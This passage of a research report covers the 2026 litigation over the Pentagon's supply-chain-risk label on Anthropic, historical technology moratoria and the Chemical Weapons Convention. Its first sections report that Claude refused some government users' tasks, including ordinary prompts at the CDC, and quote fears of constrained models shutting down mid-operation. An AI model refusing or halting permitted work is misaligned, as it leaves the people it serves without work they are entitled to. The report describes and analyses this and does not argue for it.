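Lin's ruling rests largely on how little evidence the government produced. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector said in written declarations that the company cannot reach a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found this no more likely of Anthropic than of any other software supplier. She also noted that in two years of work under the same restrictions, nobody had raised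 a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Claude had refused government users more than once. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but each new version of Claude brings new training, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

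The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals as support for the Pentagon. Lin wrote that Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it. Lin found that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and that the company had done nothing to stop it.

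Both rulings can be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over free speech, although Lin was also judging the social media posts, which are the clearest evidence of anger at Anthropic's public statements. Michael's email of 4 March supports both courts. It undermines the claim that Anthropic was a security risk, because the Pentagon would not offer a contract to a suspected saboteur. But it also suggests that the Pentagon would have forgiven the criticism if Anthropic had accepted the clause.

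### Who should decide?

The best argument for the government is that it is accountable to voters, who can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also described the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. A commander can't stop in the middle of a raid to ask whether a clause in a software contract covers it. Thayer (2026) made a similar point for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of critical software should not keep control over lawful military uses.

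The Pentagon had some evidence for its fear of a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company never wanted a role in approving operations. She cited contract wording the company had offered, which disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions (quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*).

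Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. No one disputes that the Pentagon could have switched. Lin objected to everything it did beyond that, such as forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

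The government replies that Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products, so cancelling one contract would not remove it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with subcontractors. The government's argument is the most practical part of its case, but it justifies excluding Claude only from the Pentagon's own systems and work done for the Pentagon.

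Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", means something underhand, and that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her worry applies to safeguards as well as contracts. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, then every developer manipulates its models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description also fits the models of Anthropic's rivals. Under the majority's reading, the Secretary could probably exclude any of those companies, so a developer that wants military work has a reason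 not to build in restrictions the military dislikes.

### Since the rulings

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It says in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's words pointed to other threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

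For now, Anthropic may not supply the Pentagon or work on its contracts as a subcontractor, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and with contractors on civilian work. The government has not treated the company as dangerous. In April, news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### What the rivals agreed to

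Huamani (2026) recounts in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The part of the agreement that OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and stated that the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly stated that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

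These terms mention the same two subjects as Anthropic's bans, but OpenAI's clause on weapons restates rules that the Pentagon already has and can change. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI had a serious answer. It said it would run the models on its own cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved. Anthropic had a stricter promise but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it.

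Not everyone at the rival companies agreed with their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

### What a supplier can know

Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude existed only in its contracts. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technologically, could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no direct view of how the military used the model. A safeguard on the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

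The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. Newsweek reported in November that an American strike had killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon was using Maven, a targeting system run by Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

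On that account the strike would not have breached Anthropic's ban, because a person approved it. A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every minute and a half, but several teams probably worked at once, so nobody can calculate from it how long each approval took. If an officer had only a few seconds to accept a suggested target, the approval was mostly a formality. Only the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir have the records that would show whether the ban held.

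Asking can also make a customer distrust its supplier. The Pentagon cited the executive's question to a contractor about the overseas operation as a reason to distrust Anthropic. But Lin found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. A supplier that can't see how customers use its model, and risks its contracts by asking, has to trust them to comply.

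### Which restrictions lasted

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Amazon's pause has run for six and a half years and will have lasted longer than Google's pledge if it continues past February 2027. Meta's ban on military use was in place for 16 months before the company made a large exception to it. Anthropic's two bans have been in its Pentagon terms since 2024. They are the only two of the five restrictions that a company kept after its customer threatened to punish it.

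Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition has probably lasted because the company gave up only a small business, police forces bought from others, and ending the pause would bring brief bad publicity for little revenue. The federal law that was supposed to end the pause never passed. Google kept its list of prohibited AI uses while its employees could frighten the management and its military business was small. By 2025, its employees no longer had that influence and its military business had grown.

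Keeping its two bans was expensive for Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It kept the bans partly because they were among the few limits on military work it had not already given up. Its leaders also saw them as part of the company's reason for existing, and Amodei had defended them in public so often that dropping them would have been humiliating. Most of Anthropic's customers were outside the military, and Lin's injunction kept many of them from leaving.

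The form of the promise also mattered. Google published its list on its own website and could delete it without asking anyone. Anthropic wrote its limits into the terms under which the Pentagon used Claude, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them. Anthropic could still have agreed, as its competitors more or less did.

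## When are moratoria lifted, and what replaces them?

Moratoria do not always end as planned. Amazon's pause on police use of its face-matching software is still in place because Congress never wrote the rules that were supposed to replace it.

There are three common explanations for why a moratorium ends: its conditions were met, so many people wanted the banned activity that the authority could no longer stop them, or the ban expired and nobody renewed it. Four older moratoria, in aerial bombing, genetics, virology and drones, help to test these explanations. Each stopped one use or line of work while the rest of the technology carried on.

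### Bombs from balloons

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed topics for a peace conference at The Hague, including a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives "from balloons or by similar means". Armies had so far used balloons only on a small scale, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but there was much speculation about aircraft in future wars.

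The conference adopted the ban on 29 July 1899, for five years. The text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. It was binding only in wars between states that had accepted it. Armies could still use balloons to watch the enemy or direct artillery.

An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had argued for the time limit. Balloons in 1899 drifted with the wind, so their bombs could not be aimed and would fall on civilians. Crozier thought that later aircraft might strike accurately enough to shorten a battle, and he did not want to ban their use permanently.

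Russia and Japan had both accepted the ban when they went to war in 1904. Neither is known to have bombed the other from a balloon, but unsteerable balloons were poor weapons, so they gave up little by obeying. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives 4 September 1905 as the end date for every party, the day before Russia and Japan signed their peace treaty.

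The second Hague conference met in 1907, two years after the ban had run out. By then the Wright brothers had flown, and France and Germany had steerable airships. The conference renewed the ban on 18 October, this time until the close of a third peace conference, according to the text in the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910).

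Britain and the United States ratified the renewal. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. The Ottoman Empire did not ratify either. The ban therefore did not bind most of the powers likely to fight a European war from the air.

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, the Italian lieutenant Giulio Gavotti carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, dropping four small grenades by hand over Ottoman camps near Tripoli. Italy had accepted the ban until 1905, but neither side was a party to the renewal, so the bombing did not breach it.

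The renewed ban did not apply in the First World War, because some of the countries fighting had never joined it. German airships bombed English towns from January 1915. The third peace conference never met, so the 1907 declaration has never expired. lagen.nu still lists it as in force, with 48 parties, and the UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) records that it took effect for Togo in 2004.

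Other rules took over the ban's purpose. The 1907 conference also forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, and added the words "by whatever means" so that the rule would cover aircraft. It restricts targets rather than weapons, as most later law on bombing does.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s. They usually put it into bacteria, and some feared that the bacteria could escape and spread disease.

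In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, into bacteria. They urged caution about DNA from animals but did not ask anyone to stop using it, and all other genetic research could continue. The pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out ways to contain them.

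The letter had no legal force. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, yet the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that nobody found a breach. The claim is still plausible because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and the pause lasted only seven months.

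About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. The participants agreed that most of the paused work could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

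The guidelines graded laboratories and bacteria separately. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary room where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Bacteria ranged from EK1 to EK3, with higher grades for strains less able to survive outside the laboratory. For an EK2 strain, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could survive a test simulating natural conditions. For an EK3 strain, further tests, including in animals, had to confirm this.

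Each experiment required a minimum combination of laboratory security and bacterial safety. The strictest combinations applied to DNA from species closely related to humans, because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. For most primate DNA, scientists could use either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, so safer bacteria could compensate for a less secure laboratory. Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden, including the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

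NIH had set these grades with almost no data on the danger. In 1977 a meeting of specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA scientists put into it. NIH lowered the required grades in December 1978 and exempted some experiments. It relaxed the rules again over the next few years and in 1982 replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case approval. By then most routine work needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

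The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with a certified carrier.

The grading that ended the seven-month pause has lasted half a century. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH proposed to replace them in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft that would cover all work with biohazards, including unmodified natural germs, while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research. The federal government, the institution or the individual scientist would oversee a project, depending on its risk.

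### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other germ new or stronger abilities. Supporters say it helps them recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics fear it could cause a pandemic.

In 2012 two research groups reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers observed a voluntary year-long moratorium, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, links the decision to safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu.

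The funding pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The affected laboratories could still study these viruses in other ways. Privately funded work remained legal, though the government asked scientists doing it to stop voluntarily.

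An agency could exempt a project from the pause if the agency's head judged the work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Those ten could therefore resume before the pause ended.

NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan. The NIH staff who managed the grant referred it to an internal committee, which decided that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, argues from released emails that NIH relied largely on assurances from EcoHealth, which wanted to do the research.

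NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the same day its parent department published a framework for reviewing future proposals. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reports that the framework was a condition for lifting the ban. Under the framework, a panel of experts would weigh the safety, benefits and ethics of any project likely to create or use a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic germ before the department decided whether to fund it.

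The panel had little to do. ASPR, the part of the health department that ran the process, counts four projects under the framework on its *Research Reviews* page. Two had received money before the 2014 pause, and during the pause NIH redirected that money to other work within the same grants. Scientists may have proposed few experiments of this kind, but the panel saw only what funding agencies sent it, so a narrow reading of the framework by NIH staff could also explain the small number.

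The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Trump stopped it on 5 May with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", suspended projects that might qualify, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the administration accused researchers of having used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

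NIH acted on the order quickly, giving institutions notice on 18 June that they had until the end of the month to check all their projects and report any that qualified, according to Elliott (2025). The White House, however, missed its own September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

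### The 2026 policy

The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules applied only to listed germs, but this policy applies to all germs.

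If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, a new independent body must review it. The body checks that the project falls outside the definition and may recommend changes to keep it outside. The 2017 panel, by contrast, decided whether dangerous research was worth the risk. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and all federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

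A footnote weakens the apparently absolute ban. Under the footnote, if research contributes to drugs or vaccines, that benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm to society. To decide whether a project meets the definition, scientists therefore have to do some of the weighing that a categorical ban is meant to avoid.

Scientists also have to attest in writing that their work falls outside the ban. Their university certifies the statement, and the funding agency checks it. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. This system is stronger than the old one, though it still starts with the applicant's own declaration. The policy does not ban purely computational work, such as designing a new germ on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern.

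虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new US policy for high-risk pathogen research, says the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, worries that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all research into infectious disease. According to the report, 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

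Those projects stay on hold until agencies have issued guidance and the review body is working. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline would be 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. By the later date, the suspension would have lasted more than 20 months, although it was meant to last 120 days.

### Commercial drones

In February 2007, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), setting out its policy that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. Hobbyists had that authority under a 1981 circular on model aircraft, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from schools and hospitals. According to the notice, the circular "specifically excludes" business use.

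To fly a drone, a company needed a certificate of airworthiness, as for an ordinary plane. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for drones, and these did not allow paid flights. A man could therefore film his neighbour's roof for fun, but a roofer who used the same drone to film it for a quote was breaking the rules, although the danger to people below was the same.

The FAA rarely enforced its ban on paid drone flights. Until June 2013 it sent only warnings and cease-and-desist letters, according to Arnold & Porter (2014). It then fined Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, $10,000 for an October 2011 flight in which a communications company paid him to film the University of Virginia's campus with a foam plane weighing about four pounds. The FAA alleged that he flew through a tunnel with traffic in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who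 had to dodge. It charged him with careless or reckless operation, so the case did not directly concern the ban.

Pirker replied that his plane was a model and that the rules for "aircraft" did not apply to it. Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge, agreed on 6 March 2014. He wrote that if the FAA were right, someone who threw a paper plane could be breaking federal regulations. According to Ellett and Elder (2014), in *Huerta v. Pirker*, Geraghty also found that the 2007 notice gave the FAA no power to act against model aircraft. JURIST's *Administrative judge strikes down FAA ban on commercial drones* (2014) reported that low commercial flights were now legal because the agency had not followed the formal rulemaking procedure. The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the ruling.

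In November the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals over FAA penalties, reversed it. The board held in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device "used for flight in the air", with or without a pilot on board. It declined to address wider issues, including whether the 2007 notice was a valid ban. But federal statute requires civil aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate, so the ruling gave the FAA a firmer legal basis than the notice had. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting anything.

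Larger operators risked larger fines. The FAA accused SkyPan, which took aerial photographs for corporate clients, of unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014, and proposed a fine of about $2 million. *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones* (Vanian, 2017) reported that SkyPan settled for $200,000, several months after the ban ended.

Nobody counted the illegal flights. Small drones could be bought for under $1,000, and Insurance Journal wrote in 2015 that the FAA "struggled to keep up" with their popularity. The agency had noticed as early as 2007 that some companies were flying under the circular meant for hobbyists.

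### From seven exemptions to a general rule

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to write rules for small commercial drones and let the government permit low-risk flights in the meantime. By the day of the NTSB ruling in November 2014, the FAA had granted seven exemptions, all to film production companies, according to Cooley's *NTSB Determines Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Are Within the FAA'S Jurisdiction*. By June 2016 it had granted thousands.

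The general rule took effect on 29 August 2016. Under the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), anyone aged 16 or over can fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for money after passing a written test and a security check. The drone must stay within sight, normally below 400 feet, and away from people not involved in the flight. It must fly in daylight or twilight, at no more than 100 miles an hour. Operators can apply for a waiver of most of these limits.

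Before the rule, drone pilots needed a licence for manned aircraft, and a commercial licence takes at least 250 hours of flying. The FAA conceded that this training was largely irrelevant to drones and did not teach pilots how to handle a lost control link. It estimated that a new pilot would spend $150 to qualify under the rule.

The rule regulates weight, height, speed and distance, which affect the danger to people below, whereas the old ban depended on whether somebody was paying. Hobbyists kept their own, lighter rules in 2016, but Congress narrowed the difference in 2018, and they now also have to pass a short safety test.

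### Conditions, demand and expiry

| Moratorium | Who imposed it | What stayed allowed | How well it held | What ended it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899–1905 | States at the Hague conference | Balloons for observation | No known breach, but little temptation | Its end date | A renewal that most of the air powers refused |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | Most genetic research | No known breach, but no inspections | The Asilomar meeting | Safety rules graded by risk, later relaxed |
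| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | US government | Other virus research and private funding | Ten of 21 halted projects exempted, and at least one disputed case | A new review framework | Four reviews, then a suspension and a new ban |
| Commercial drone flights, 2007–16 | FAA | Hobby flights | Weakly enforced, with breaches that nobody counted | A rule ordered by Congress | A written test and flight limits |

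Both pauses in biology ended because conditions set in advance were met, and neither set of conditions required proof that the work was safe. The Berg letter called for a conference and containment procedures for recombinant DNA research, and the US government wanted a review process for gain-of-function research. Most of the reassuring evidence on recombinant DNA came in 1977 or later, after the experiments had resumed.

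A conditional ban seems to end quickly when the people who want it lifted can meet the condition themselves. The scientists who wanted to resume their work organised the Asilomar meeting, and OpenAI could satisfy most of the Italian regulator's demands within weeks. Amazon's pause, by contrast, depended on Congress, which had no particular reason to act. The whaling moratorium depended on a reassessment by 1990 and a vote to change the zero catch limits, and whaling countries never had the votes. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years although the same government controlled both the pause and the condition.

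Demand explains the drone case best, and it overwhelmed the permit system at least as much as it overwhelmed enforcement. Thousands of companies asked for permission instead of flying without it, and many of them had insurers, clients and lawyers who would not have accepted illegal flights. By granting the same exemption a few thousand times, the FAA had already worked out most of what a general rule would say, and it acknowledged that the exempted flights were similar to those the 2016 rule allowed.

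In 2012 Congress had also ordered the FAA to write rules, and by late 2014 the agency was about two years behind schedule. Without that order, the FAA might have kept issuing exemptions for longer.

Only the balloon ban simply expired. The governments that met in 1907 could all have renewed it. But because it had an end date, France and Germany could just decline to join a new ban instead of publicly renouncing one. California's ban on face recognition in police cameras ended in a similar way, when a bill to extend it failed. The 1907 declaration had no end date and is formally still in force, but it did not stop any air raids by the countries that stayed out.

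A broader ban on gain-of-function research followed less than nine years after the pause ended. The relaxation of the DNA rules probably lasted longer because NIH loosened them publicly and in steps, as evidence built up that the work was safer than people had feared. The gain-of-function framework led to only four reviews in about seven years, which produced no comparable evidence. Many scientists think the virus that causes Covid-19 spread to people from animals, but others suspect a laboratory accident, and a review panel that had hardly met could do little to reassure them.

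## Which bans on uses of dual-use technology have lasted, and why?

Some bans on one use of a technology have lasted for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, an international ban on blinding lasers since 1998, and an American ban on most lie-detector tests at work since 1988. Toxic chemicals, lasers and polygraphs all remain lawful for other purposes. Other restrictions ended sooner, including the pause on recombinant DNA, which lasted seven months, and the American ban on commercial drone flights, which lasted about nine years.

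### A definition that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Many poisons have ordinary uses, so a simple list of forbidden chemicals would not have worked. Phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

Article II of the treaty, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore defines every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose. Even then, it is exempt only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity,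 such as burning poisonous rocket fuel; and law enforcement.

The criterion covers poisons that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the treaty. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists had studied it as a painkiller but gave up because a safe dose was too close to a lethal one. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), using any toxic chemical to kill somebody makes it a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. The organisation did not rule on how Navalny died.

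Intent is hard to prove, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's reference to "types and quantities" lets inspectors check whether the chemicals present fit their stated purpose. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Japanese whaling when it compared the number of whales with the research that supposedly required them.

### Five tonnes and five hundred

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint-pen ink and textile printing, and it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. If a textile printer uses 5 tonnes of it a year and keeps about that much in its warehouse, the chemical does not count as a weapon, because the purpose is lawful and the quantity fits that purpose.

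Now suppose the same firm holds 500 tonnes, a hundred years' supply, and its manager gives the same explanation. There could be an innocent reason, such as a huge new contract, and the firm's orders, machines and sales would show it. Without such a reason, the quantity no longer fits the purpose, and the Convention treats the stock as a chemical weapon even if nobody has made any gas.

In 1983 Iraq ordered 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which the Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* traced to a Belgian plant owned by the American company Phillips Petroleum. Belgium required no export licence at the time. Phillips refused a second order of similar size the next year, after reports that Iraq was using mustard gas. A company spokesman said that nothing about the first order had looked suspicious. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel writes that the order's unusual size was the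 main reason people later assumed it was for mustard gas. Iraq told UN inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center.

A careful buyer can avoid the quantity test by splitting orders. In 1985 Phillips sold 5 tonnes to a Spanish firm that supplied textile manufacturers. Belgium's trade minister later told parliament he believed this shipment had also reached Iraq, although both companies said it had been destroyed. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, judged that smugglers' methods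 had not fundamentally changed since.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and what inspectors may visit, but not what counts as a weapon. Chlorine is not on any schedule, yet dropping it on a town still breaches the Convention.

| Category | Example | Declare above (a year) | Inspectable above (a year) | Inspections in 2025 |
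|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with few other uses | Sulfur mustard, ricin | Strict limits, with at most 1 tonne per country | All declared facilities | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients and poisons with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (as little as 1 kg for others) | 10 tonnes (as little as 10 kg for others) | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
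| Other plants making organic chemicals | Unlisted products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes | 130 |

Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a British firm that produces, processes or consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year has to declare the amount, the purpose, and any imports and exports by country. The imaginary textile printer would have to file a declaration for its 5 tonnes but would not face a routine inspection. If it used 500 tonnes, it would be at 50 times the inspection threshold.

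The Convention's inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2025, in 39 of the 193 member countries. This is a small sample, and the OPCW has warned that travel costs and security problems may prevent it from completing the 210 visits planned for 2026. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments are also supposed to enforce the rules at home, but 62 members had no law for this or only a partial one, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

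### The weapons destroyed and the weapons used

Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to India's national authority, NACWC. Russia and the United States owned more than nine tenths of the total. The United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, and the OPCW verified the destruction (OPCW, 2023). This brought the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a kind of weapon that its members already owned.

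Syria lied about its stockpile when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept others. Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use chemical weapons, including chlorine, an ordinary industrial product. OPCW investigators found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. In January 2026 they concluded that Assad's forces had also dropped a cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

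Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors in. They have more than 100 possible sites to visit. In January 2026 they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed the cylinders a month earlier. The work has gone better since. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). But Koblentz warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction.

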